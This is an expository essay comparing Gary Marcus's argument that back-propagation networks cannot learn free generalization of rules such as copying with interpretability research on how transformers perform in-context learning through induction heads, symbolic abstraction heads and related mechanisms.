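# In-context learning as a reply to Marcus's The Algebraic Mind

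## What did Marcus claim that multilayer perceptrons cannot learn?

In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with the usual kind of training cannot extend a rule as simple as "copy the input" to items outside the region that its training examples cover. An MLP is a network of input, hidden and output nodes in successive layers, joined by adjustable weights. Marcus devoted much of the book to MLPs while asking more broadly whether the mind manipulates symbols, as algebra and computer programs do, and whether the neural networks that many psychologists then favoured as models of the mind could work without symbols.

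Language models have revived the dispute because they show in-context learning. After a few examples of a task in the prompt, a model will often apply the task to a new item, with no change to its weights. The reply to Marcus is that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, pick up rules such as copying from examples in the prompt and apply them to arbitrary symbols, so neural networks can learn what he said they could not.

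Whether that conclusion follows depends on exactly what he said, and the usual paraphrase gets it wrong.

### How an MLP computes and learns

In *Multilayer Perceptrons*, the second chapter of his book, Marcus (2001) explains how these networks work. Each node's activation and each connection's weight are numbers. A hidden or output node multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through an activation function, usually a smooth curve from 0 to 1. The weights start at random values. In training, the programmer supplies inputs with their target outputs, and a learning algorithm makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error.

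Back-propagation is the most common such algorithm. It changes the weight from hidden node h to output node o by

Δw(h→o) = η · δ(o) · a(h), where δ(o) = (t(o) − a(o)) · a(o) · (1 − a(o)).

Here a is an activation, t a target, and η a small constant, the learning rate. The weight from input node i to hidden node h changes by

Δw(i→h) = η · δ(h) · a(i), where δ(h) = a(h) · (1 − a(h)) · Σ δ(k) · w(h→k).

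The sum runs over all the output nodes k, so δ(h) measures how much h contributed to the total error. Most of Marcus's argument follows from these two updates.

### The claim and its scope

Marcus (2001) makes the argument in his third chapter, *Relations between Variables*. He focuses on universally quantified one-to-one mappings (UQOTOMs), which are rules that apply to every item in a domain and give each a different output. Examples are the identity function f(x) = x and adding *-ing* to a verb stem. He chose these rules because every new input requires a new output, so memorized answers don't help. In his sense, someone generalizes freely if they can apply such a rule to any item in the class, however unlike the examples it is.

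Marcus calls the simple claim "Multilayer perceptrons cannot represent rules" incorrect, although people often summarize his book as saying that neural networks cannot represent variables. What a network can represent depends on how it encodes a variable. Suppose one input node stands for x, one output node for y, and the activation function is linear. With a connection weight of 1.0, the network computes y = x for any number, and with a weight of 2.0 it computes y = 2x. Leaving aside some caveats about nonlinear activation functions and peculiar encodings, such a network has to represent a universal one-to-one mapping. Training can only choose among such mappings, so the network could never learn the arbitrary pairings in a telephone book. Marcus counts such a network as implementing an algebraic rule.

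Most networks in the psychological literature spread a variable over many nodes, for instance one per binary digit or one per word, which makes them more flexible. Some weight settings carry each digit straight across, so the network copies its input in essentially the way a logic chip does. The network can therefore represent the rule, but back-propagation does not learn it from partial evidence. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the journal article behind much of the chapter, states explicitly that his argument concerns learning, not representation. He contrasts it with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's older proof that perceptrons without a hidden layer cannot even represent "exclusive or".

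Marcus claimed that an MLP does not extend universal one-to-one mappings outside its training space if it spreads a variable over many nodes and learns by back-propagation or a similarly local algorithm. He did not say that no network could. He describes several networks that can bind a particular item to a variable, which is one of the five properties he says a rule-using system needs.

### Why the network turns 1111 into 1110

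His standard example has four training items, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each of which maps to itself. What should 1111 map to? The people Marcus asked said 1111. His network generally produced 1110. (One sentence in the chapter gives the constant final digit of the training items as 1; that is a slip.)

An input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training. The first three digits each took both values in training, but the fourth was always 0. The eight strings that end in 0 (the even numbers in binary) are therefore inside the space, including 0110, which was not a training item. The eight that end in 1 (the odd numbers) are outside it.

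Marcus attributes the failure to what he calls training independence, which has an input half and an output half. Input independence concerns the weights that leave an input node. The update to each of these weights has the node's activation, a(i), as a factor. The fourth input node is off throughout training, so the update is always zero and the weights keep their random starting values, whatever the error and whatever happens to the other three input nodes. This derivation requires "off" to mean 0. If the constant value is something else, such as −1, the weights do change, and Marcus offers only the observation that the network seems to learn nothing about such a node except to keep producing the constant.

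Output independence means that the update to the weights entering an output node contains the target and activation of that node and of no other output node. The fourth output node's target is always 0 and a(o) lies between 0 and 1, so δ(o) is negative on every trial. Because the hidden activations are positive, every weight into the fourth node decreases on every trial. Once those weights are all negative, no pattern of hidden activity can raise the node's activation above 0.5, including the pattern that 1111 produces. The first three output nodes have learned to match their inputs, but their targets and activations don't appear in the fourth node's update.

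Marcus grants that the first three output nodes help shape what the hidden nodes compute, and may shape it well, because the blame score δ(h) sums the errors of every output node. But however useful the hidden nodes are as inputs, and however many nodes or layers are added, the fourth output node still has to learn its own weights for them from its own targets, which were always 0.

Marcus's simulations support this. In one, he trained a network with ten nodes in each layer on all 1,024 ten-digit binary strings, and it learned to copy them. When he trained it only on even numbers, it changed the final 1 of an odd number to a 0. Varying the learning rate, the order of the examples, and the number of hidden nodes and layers made no difference.

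### The comparison with people

Marcus accepts 1110 as a mathematically sound extension of the training items, in which the final digit is never 1. He objects that people extend the data differently, so such a network is a poor model of people wherever they generalize freely. He allows that they do not always do so. For example, when volunteers adapted their pointing to false feedback at one or two locations, the adjustment faded with distance from those locations.

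The evidence about people is informal for the 1111 example, but Marcus's examples from language are better. An English speaker, for instance, can say that Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev without knowing any verb that sounds like it. The most famous evidence comes from infants.

In *Relations between Variables* Marcus relies on an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 1999. Sixteen seven-month-old infants listened for about two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" from a speech synthesizer. Some heard an ABA pattern (*ga ti ga*, *li na li*) and others an ABB pattern (*ga ti ti*, *li na na*). Then they heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*, from a loudspeaker beside a flashing light, and an observer timed how long they looked at the light. The infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds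 when it was familiar, and 15 of the 16 looked longer when it was unfamiliar.

The second and third experiments ruled out simpler explanations. In the second, the test syllables differed from one another in phonetic features, such as voicing, that had not varied during familiarization, so infants could not succeed by learning a sequence of features (7.35 seconds against 5.6, again 15 of 16 infants). The third compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled syllable, so infants could not succeed just by listening for one (8.5 seconds against 6.4, all 16 infants).

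This finding is now in serious doubt. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the second experiment with the original syllables on 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. Looking times were 6.60 seconds for the unfamiliar pattern and 6.52 for the familiar one, and a Bayesian analysis found moderate evidence of no effect (a Bayes factor of about three). Technical faults affected data from two of the laboratories, and the researchers suggest that the English-sounding syllables may have been too new to infants in the Netherlands.

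*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested 839 infants between five and twelve months old in 30 laboratories, with new stimuli, and reported strong evidence for a null effect. Thirty of the 31 samples showed no evidence of rule learning, which makes it harder to attribute the null result to conditions at individual laboratories. *Brief Report*, a preprint on 86 of those infants tested twice, six months apart, also found no evidence of rule learning.

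Geambașu and colleagues, however, summarize a meta-analysis of 63 experiments that did find an overall effect, though with wide variation and signs of publication bias. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) look back on a decade of such collaborations and warn that larger samples alone cannot resolve some limitations of infant research methods. A null result from looking times may therefore partly reflect the measure.

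The failed replications matter little to Marcus's claim about networks, because training independence follows from the update equations and adults generalize copying whether or not seven-month-olds do. They do weaken his further suggestion that free generalization has roots early in infancy. They also make the infant data a weaker test between rival networks, at least nine of which had appeared within a year of the experiment.

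### Known symbols in new roles

The fourth input node was never on during training, so one could object that the network's failure on 1111 is unsurprising. Marcus addresses this objection with a second simulation. He added a fifth input node as a switch. The network had to copy the other four digits when the switch was on and invert them when it was off, so that 1110 became 0001. He trained the network to invert all 16 strings, which gave it many examples with the fourth digit at each value, but to copy only strings that ended in 0. The network still failed to copy 1111.

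The fourth output node was trained on only three of the four combinations of switch and digit: invert with 0 gave 1, invert with 1 gave 0, and copy with 0 gave 0. The rule "output 1 only if the switch is set to invert and the digit is 0" fits all three, but it gives 0 for the missing combination, copy with 1, where the correct output is 1. The first three output nodes were trained on all four combinations, but because of output independence, that training does not carry over to the fourth.

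Marcus got the same result when he first trained a network to copy every digit of a string and then taught it to reverse strings, using only even numbers. The network did not reverse the odd ones. But adults who are told that W X H becomes H X W and that H K X becomes X K H will turn S O C into C O S, although none of those three letters appeared in the examples.

A test item can be new in two ways. It may be an unseen symbol, which never occurred in training, so the network has learned nothing about it. Or it may be a known symbol in a new role, which occurred in training but never in the position or function that the test requires. The letters S, O and C are known symbols in a new role for any literate adult. So are most tokens in a language model's prompt, since nearly all of them will have occurred somewhere in its training text.

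Marcus tried both on a network by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, which reads a sentence word by word and predicts the next word. The network has one input node and one output node for each word in its vocabulary, and it feeds its previous hidden activations back in as a memory of earlier words. Marcus trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" and then gave it "a blicket is a ...". People complete this with "blicket", but the network sometimes activated *rose* or *tulip* and sometimes activated nothing strongly, depending on its random starting weights. It still failed after Marcus made *blicket* a known word by adding training sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket".

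Elman replied in 1998. According to *Relations between Variables*, he showed that his network could generalize a function that was not one-to-one, on items inside the training space, and Marcus answered that this did not bear on his point. This is Marcus's own, unfriendly account (he says the reply "obscured the issues"), but the distinction is real. Marcus had himself trained the network on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan. Given the new fragment "John blickets ...", it activated both *Mary* and *Susan* to about 0.70, much as a person might expect either name. The network can complete that fragment with words that completed similar sentences in training, whereas for "A blicket is a ..." the correct completion is a word that has not completed any earlier sentence of that form.

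### How much depends on the encoding

Elman also suggested that the network need not give each word its own node, and this suggestion has held up better. In a distributed encoding, a word is a pattern over many nodes, and each node takes part in many words, so a new word may consist entirely of features that training has already covered. The first of Marcus's two answers was that this helps only if training has varied every feature that the test requires. The training in the second infant experiment had not done so, and Elman's network still failed when Marcus ran it on those syllables with phonetic features as inputs.

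The second was that overlapping patterns become ambiguous when a network has to output several candidates at once, as Elman's does when more than one word could come next. If *a* is 1010, *b* is 1100, *c* is 0011 and *d* is 0101, then *a* and *d* together give 1111, and so do *b* and *c*.

Later mathematical work bears out how much the encoding matters. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, studied networks that judge whether two letters are the same, a simpler job than producing a copy. In training, the words AA, GG, LL and MM are good and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. The test words are YY and YZ. Let D be the training data, let L(D, w) be the rating that a network trained on D gives to the word w, and let τ be the operation that swaps Y and Z wherever either is the second letter. No training word contains Y or Z, so τ(D) = D. Suppose also that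 the learning procedure is indifferent to τ, meaning that if one applies τ to the data and to the test word together, the rating stays the same. Then

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY).

The network has to rate YY and YZ alike, and so it must get at least one of them wrong.

If each letter has its own input node, swapping Y and Z only swaps two nodes, and gradient descent from random weights treats both nodes alike. Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove that deep feedforward networks under standard gradient training are indifferent to τ, as are recurrent networks under somewhat tighter conditions. With random starting weights, the two ratings have the same probability distribution but need not match in any single run. The result also holds under suitable conditions when the letters are encoded as orthogonal vectors. With overlapping distributed encodings, the networks in their experiments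 generalized partially to the new letters.

The theorem applies to YY and YZ when Y and Z are unseen symbols. If Y appears as a second letter in the training data without a matching word for Z, τ(D) no longer equals D and the proof does not apply. For known symbols in new roles, the case against MLPs relies on Marcus's own argument from output independence and on his simulations.

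## How does a transformer apply a rule to arbitrary symbols in its prompt?

A transformer's MLPs alternate with attention heads, which compare positions in the text and copy information from one to another. Researchers have traced how these heads let a language model continue a pattern with tokens that never appeared in that pattern during training.

### Attention

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vector layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and an MLP then processes each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position.

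Each head has three matrices of learned weights. It multiplies the vector at every position by these matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The query encodes what to look for, the key encodes what a position can match on, and the value is the information that other positions can copy from it. To update position i, the head compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i:

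α(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j)) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(m))

output(i) = Σ α(i, j) v(j)

The first sum, over m, and the second, over j, both run over the available positions. (In practice, models first divide each dot product by a constant.) The attention weights α are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. The model transforms this average and adds the result to the vector at position i.

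Suppose a head copies colour words, and the first number in a key is 1 for a colour word and 0 for anything else. In the prompt "red cup on", the keys might be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the query at "on" might be (4, 0). The dot products are 4, 0 and 0, which give attention weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the output is close to the value of "red". If the prompt began with "blue" instead, the same head would copy the value of "blue" using the same matrices.

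Attention differs from Marcus's networks in two ways. An attention weight depends on the tokens in the current prompt, whereas a connection weight in an MLP stays fixed after training. An attention head also uses the same matrices at every position, so what it learns at one position applies at the others, whereas Marcus's network had separate weights for each digit.

### Induction heads

Two attention heads in different layers can together continue a repeated string, whatever its tokens are. Suppose the prompt is K T B R K, a random string that has just started to repeat.

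1. The earlier head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The position of T now carries the information that K came before it, the position of B that T came before it, and so on.
2. The later head, the induction head, forms its query at the second K from the current token. Its keys come from what the earlier head wrote. The query therefore matches the position that K preceded, which is the position of T.
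3. The value at that position represents T itself, so the induction head copies T and raises its score as the next token.

After the model outputs T, the same steps produce B and then R. The heads don't need a stored table of which tokens tend to follow which.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, which their group at Anthropic had already found in small models, account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They define an induction head as one that, on a repeated random string, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score. The order of the tokens in such a string is out of distribution, since no training text is likely to contain it, but nearly all the tokens themselves are symbols that appeared in training.

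Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never gained much of this advantage. They cannot form induction heads, because an induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a key could include information from the previous token, one-layer models gained the advantage too.

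The best evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning comes from small models without MLPs, where almost all in-context learning disappeared when Olsson and colleagues removed these heads. They did not remove the heads in their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms that combine heads across layers may form at the same time as induction heads. Their measure of in-context learning counts anything that makes later text easier to predict, such as a recurring name, so on its own it is weak evidence that a model applies rules.

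Literal matching is not enough to complete "a rose is a rose, a lily is a lily, a blicket is a ...", a longer version of the fragment that Elman's network failed to complete. If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, "a" appears five times before the final one, followed by *rose* twice, *lily* twice and *blicket* once. Matching on more of the context makes the prediction worse, because only *rose* and *lily* have followed "is a". To predict *blicket*, the model has to use the relation between the two nouns in each clause.

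Some induction heads do match more loosely. Olsson and colleagues gave their 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "July bird: 0" and "June grape: 1", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category, and it also passed the test on random strings. Even so, the right number had already followed a similar line, which is not true of *blicket*.

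### Copying tokens and copying words

Most language models split rarer words into several tokens, so copying a word can mean copying a sequence. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models do this in two ways. Token induction heads copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads attend to the last token of a word, where models tend to gather the whole word's meaning, and copy the word as a unit. The researchers found the concept heads by looking for heads that raise the probability of a word's second token before the model has produced its first.

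They then disabled each kind of head by replacing its output with its average output on ordinary text. With its token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, could no longer copy nonsense strings, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Disabling the concept heads made it worse at those three tasks, but it could still copy nonsense strings. It could copy lists of English words in either case. Two of the three other models behaved similarly, but the results of disabling token heads in the third, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear.

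With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied word for word. With the same number disabled, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Feucht and colleagues made the nonsense strings by shuffling the tokens of real documents, to avoid tokens that the models had hardly seen in training. So the experiment shows that copying an arbitrary sequence of familiar tokens depends on heads that operate regardless of meaning. It does not explain how a model chooses *blicket* over *rose*, since copying a word as a unit still requires attending to the right word.

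### Three stages for an abstract pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that requires this choice, using the ABA and ABB patterns of the infant experiment with random tokens in place of syllables. Each prompt contains two complete examples and an incomplete one, such as *iac ilege iac*, *ptest yi ptest*, *ks ixe ...*, where the answer is *ks*. The examples share no tokens, so the model cannot find the answer by looking up what followed *ixe* earlier. A model that repeated one of the last two tokens at random would be right half the time. Llama-3.1 70B, a larger model from Meta, was right on 95% of 2,000 prompts.

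Yang and colleagues argue that three kinds of attention head produce the answer.

*Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, identify the role of the third token in each complete example. At the second *iac*, the head compares tokens and finds the first *iac*. It then copies a value that represents the first *iac*'s position within the example rather than the token itself. Its output therefore amounts to "same as the first item", and the output at the second *ptest* in the next example is much the same. Yang and colleagues call this role the variable A. In an ABB example, the output would be "same as the second item", or B.

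*Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, operate at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. They attend to the third item of each complete example, locating it mainly by its position in the example, and copy the variable there, which is A for this prompt.

In later layers, *retrieval heads* convert the variable back into a token. The query represents A and matches the first item of the incomplete example. The value at that position represents the token *ks*, which becomes the model's answer.

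Retrieval works only if the model has already bound *ks* to A, that is, marked it as the A item of its example. Yang and colleagues did not establish this step themselves. They assume that the model adds a representation of the variable to the vector at the position of *ks*, as earlier research on other tasks suggests.

#### Separating role from identity

How can one tell whether a head carries a token's role or the token itself? Yang and colleagues constructed pairs of prompts in which the answer is the same token but has a different role:

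| | ABA prompt | ABB prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First example | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac |
| Second example | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest |
| Incomplete example | ks ixe ... | ixe ks ... |
| Correct answer | ks | ks |

They ran the model on the ABB prompt, saved the output of one head at one position, and inserted it at the same position while the model processed the ABA prompt. If the head carries the token, nothing should change, because the relevant tokens are the same in both prompts. If it carries the role, the model should treat the ABA prompt as ABB and answer *ixe*, which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

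They scored each head by how far the swap moved the model towards *ixe*:

s = [f\*(ixe) − f\*(ks)] − [f(ixe) − f(ks)]

Here f is the score that the model gives to a token on the original ABA prompt, and f\* is the token's score after the swap. Swapping at the third item of each complete example picked out the symbol abstraction heads in the early layers, and swapping at the end of the prompt picked out the symbolic induction heads in the middle layers.

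To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped only the last two tokens, so one prompt ended in *ks ixe* and the other in *ixe ks*. A head that carries only the role should have no effect, while a head that carries the token should change the answer. The heads that changed the answer appeared in later layers.

Next, the researchers removed heads of each kind, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same drop. The swaps had already shown that changing these heads changes the answer in the predicted way, and this result shows that the model needs them to answer correctly.

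The symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads separate role from identity imperfectly, since their outputs also contain some information about the particular tokens. But a linear classifier trained on those outputs to distinguish the roles A and B was over 98% accurate on prompts made of entirely different tokens.

The symbolic induction heads are mostly different heads from the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described. Across all the heads in the model, scores on the tests for the two types had a correlation of only 0.11. For this task at least, the model does not follow an abstract pattern just by using its string-copying heads more loosely.

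#### How general the circuit is

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. With ten examples in the prompt, nine were nearly perfect. The exceptions were the four versions of GPT-2, an early and much smaller language model from OpenAI, which also showed little or no sign of symbol abstraction heads. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models? (2026)* reports that transformers trained from scratch on a similar task develop such heads too.

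The same three stages appeared in Llama-3.1 70B when it solved letter-string analogies (*i j k* becomes *i j l*, so what does *w x y* become?) and verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. But the model does not seem to have one set of heads that handles every kind of relation, since the scores of symbolic induction heads on synonyms and on antonyms had a correlation of −0.63. For letter strings, the model appears to use attention to retrieve a letter and then its MLP layers to find the next or previous letter of the alphabet.

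The circuit exists even when the prompt has no examples. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced it in three model families and found that it already works while accuracy is still low. The causal contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Inserting activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. So a model acquires the ability to match and copy in training, and largely uses an ABA prompt to select among abilities it already has.

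Yang and colleagues used random English tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary as test items, so nearly all of the items were known symbols in a new role. For example, the model had almost certainly never encountered *ks* and *ixe* as the first two items of an ABA pattern.

### Tokens with no fixed meaning

A token in an ordinary language model carries associations from training, even when an experimenter picks it at random. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids these associations by training small transformers on text in which no token has a fixed meaning.

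Their task uses finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, like the quarter turns of a square, where one turn followed by another is also a turn. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every other unchanged, and every element must have an inverse. Each training sequence lists up to 200 facts, such as "kb = i", and the model learns to predict the answers. The vocabulary has 16 letters, which the researchers reassign to group elements at random for every sequence. The letter *g* might be the identity in one sequence and a quarter turn in the next, so the model can work out its meaning only from the other facts there.

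With 200 facts in the prompt, the model could answer about 90% of questions by copying an earlier fact. Todd and colleagues therefore tested it on questions for which neither the fact itself nor its reverse ("bk" for "kb") appeared anywhere in the sequence. Given enough facts, accuracy was still nearly perfect. It was also nearly perfect on groups with eight elements that the researchers had left out of training. (There are five such groups, and training included two.)

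The model did well on semigroups, which are associative but may lack an identity or inverses, and worse on quasigroups, which need not be associative. Its performance collapsed on magmas, which can have any multiplication table. This collapse does not count against the model, because a missing entry in an arbitrary table generally cannot be inferred from the others.

The researchers found three mechanisms beyond plain copying.

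In *commutative copying*, the model answers "ab =" by finding "ba" and copying its result. The head that does this also does the plain copying. It copies from "ba" even in groups where order matters, so it sometimes promotes a wrong answer.

In *identity recognition*, one head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the letter that earlier facts have shown to be the identity. For example, if "kp = p" has shown that *k* is the identity, then for "km =" the second head lowers the score of *k*, which leaves *m* with the higher score.

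In *closure-based cancellation*, the model collects the letters that belong to the same group as those in the question and eliminates the ones that other facts rule out. Suppose a group consists of *k*, *m* and *p*, and the sequence contains "mk = m" and "mp = k". In a group, combining *m* with different elements always gives different results, so "mm" can be neither *m* nor *k* and must be *p*.

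The model scored between 97% and 100% on questions designed to test plain copying and each of these three mechanisms, but only 60% on questions that required it to chain facts together using associativity. It had therefore learned several useful consequences of the group rules but had only partly learned associativity, which is one of the rules.

The tests present new combinations of assignments and facts, and one test also uses a new group. All 16 letters occur in both training and testing, however, and random reassignment will have placed each letter in a great many roles. The tests therefore contain no unseen symbols and don't, in any strong sense, put known symbols in new roles.

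In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tracked how a transformer learned as they trained it on 450,000 short programs. Each program has lines such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j", and ends with a request for the value of one variable. To find *w*, the model has to trace it back through *j* and *k* to 2 and ignore assignments outside that chain. The chains have up to four steps.

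At first the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56% with a shortcut, giving the digit from the first line or sometimes the second. Much later in training, its accuracy on unseen programs rose to over 99.9%.

To see how the trained model did this, the researchers changed the digit at the start of a chain, saved the resulting activations, and inserted them into a run on the original program. This let them trace the digit along the chain and identify attention heads that pass it from one assignment to the next. The model also kept its earlier shortcut. The general method developed on top of the shortcut and overrides it when the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

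The test programs used the same 26 letters, ten digits and chain lengths as the training programs, so Wu and colleagues tested new combinations of symbols that had appeared in training. None of the experiments described here was designed to test a symbol that was absent from training.

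## Does this refute Marcus, or build what he asked for?

A transformer's ability to apply a rule to a symbol absent from training depends on whether the answer has to include that symbol. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, tested Marcus's 1998 criticism mathematically. They prove that it holds for MLPs and conclude that it is "not valid" for transformers. But they also prove that transformers fail when they have to copy an unseen symbol into the answer, which is closer to what Marcus claimed.

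### Recognizing a pattern in unseen symbols

Boix-Adserà and colleagues study *template tasks*. A template is a string with wildcards, such as αα or αβ, and each template has a label. Substituting a different token for each distinct wildcard produces an example. In the same/different task, αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1. The training data might be AA and BB (+1) and AB and BA (−1). The test strings are CC and CD, whose letters never occurred in training.

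An MLP with a separate input node for each letter in each position fails this test however much data it gets. Because of input independence, the weights for C and D never change from their random starting values. By a symmetry argument like that of Brugiapaglia and colleagues, the network's average output over random starts is the same for CC and CD. If we call this average a, the average squared error is at least (a − 1)² on CC and at least (a + 1)² on CD. For any value of a, at least one of these bounds is 1 or more.

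The proof covers every task whose templates consist only of wildcards and do not all share one label. Some weight settings would solve such a task, but training does not find them, as Marcus also held.

Attention succeeds because it compares tokens with one another. These comparisons can be shown as a grid with a 1 wherever two positions hold the same token and a 0 elsewhere. The grid for AA is all ones, while the grid for AB has ones only on the diagonal. The grid doesn't depend on which letters are used, so CC has the same grid as AA even if C is new. Even an attention head with random weights is sensitive to this pattern, because it tends to give similar scores to two copies of a token and unrelated scores to two different tokens. The network's internal vectors for CC therefore relate to those for most of the training strings as the vectors for AA do, and a final layer trained on enough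 of these strings labels CC correctly.

The theorem bounds the error on any string that fits a template, including strings of unseen symbols:

error ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, and C is a constant that depends on the task and the network's settings. The bound holds with probability close to 1 − δ when n is large. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one token fills a wildcard in a template. Both n and ρ must be large, so a million examples built from the same ten letters would not be enough.

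The theorem applies to a one-layer transformer in the limit of infinite width, where only the final layer is trained and all other weights stay random. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer transformers to classify tiny programs by which variable they print. These generalized to new variable names, but needed a very large number of examples for such a simple task. Adding one trainable number to each attention head, which makes it easier to match identical tokens, cut the data needed about tenfold.

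The theorem is an incomplete reply to Marcus. His one-to-one mappings require a new output for every new input, but the same/different task has only two outputs, and both occur in training. The theorem shows that transformers escape the input half of training independence but does not address the output half.

### Producing an unseen symbol

In the copying task, the only template is α and the label is also α. A network trained to answer A with A, B with B and C with C must therefore answer D with D.

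Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyse a network that consists of attention heads alone and uses the same vector for a token on input and output. With one token in the prompt, each head has nowhere else to attend, so everything depends on the matrix M that turns the token's vector into an output. Let e(t) be the vector for token t, with a length of about 1. The network's score for answering D with D is e(D) · M e(D). Leaving aside the terms that lower the scores of wrong answers, early training on A, B and C adds to M roughly

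η [e(A)e(A)ᵀ + e(B)e(B)ᵀ + e(C)e(C)ᵀ],

where η is a small constant. This raises the score for D by

η [(e(A) · e(D))² + (e(B) · e(D))² + (e(C) · e(D))²].

Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so all three terms are close to zero. The network learns to copy A, B and C but learns almost nothing about copying D. According to the theorem, the error on D does not fall at all at the start of training in the limit of many dimensions. The proof covers only that early stage, but in experiments, trained transformers also became worse at copying unseen tokens as the number of dimensions increased.

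Replacing M with M + bI, where I is the identity matrix and b is a single trainable number, fixes the failure. The new term adds b to the score for copying any token. Training on A, B and C raises b, which increases the score for copying D by the same amount as it does for them.

This agrees closely with Marcus's output independence. When token vectors are nearly perpendicular, each token behaves much like a separate output node, and learning to produce one does not carry over to another. In a transformer, however, the separation is a matter of degree, because vectors with fewer dimensions overlap more. The repair also resembles the network that Marcus said could generalize copying freely, in which a single weight of 1.0 connects one input node to one output node, because in both cases one number controls copying for every possible item.

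Large language models may acquire something similar without the extra parameter. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that some heads in the pretrained GPT-2 have matrices with unusually large numbers along the diagonal, where adding bI would increase them. Even so, when they trained GPT-2 from scratch, adding two trainable numbers per head, one for matching and one for copying, slightly improved its predictions of Wikipedia text. This added 288 numbers to a model with 117 million parameters.

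A made-up word in a prompt is an easier case than D. A language model receives *blicket* as a sequence of word pieces that each occurred many times in training, both as input and as the correct next token. The model could therefore have learned to copy every piece, and only their order is new. The copying theorem concerns tokens that never occurred in training, so it gives no reason to expect failure on *blicket*, and a model's success does not contradict it.

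### Networks without attention

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Melody Li and Taylor Webb report that a network without attention can succeed on abstract patterns, so attention may not be what lets transformers escape Marcus's argument. They trained networks from scratch on prompts of five tokens, such as *p q p r s*. The first three tokens follow an ABA or ABB pattern, and the network has to complete a second example of the same pattern, here with *r*.

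To find out whether a network represents the rule separately from the tokens, they averaged its activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and, separately, over many ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the activations and added the ABB average. The *flip rate* is the fraction of prompts on which the network then gives the opposite rule's answer, *s* in the example. A high flip rate means the network's answer depends on a representation of the rule that works across different tokens.

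In transformers, the flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules (100 tokens) | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of tokens confined to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

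With vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, the transformers first solved the task by some other method, and their flip rates rose only much later in training.

Architecture mattered much less. The flip rate was still 100% when Li and Webb gave each position its own MLP weights, or used one matrix for queries, keys and values. It was about 90% when they replaced the dot product in attention with a small MLP. An MLP with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

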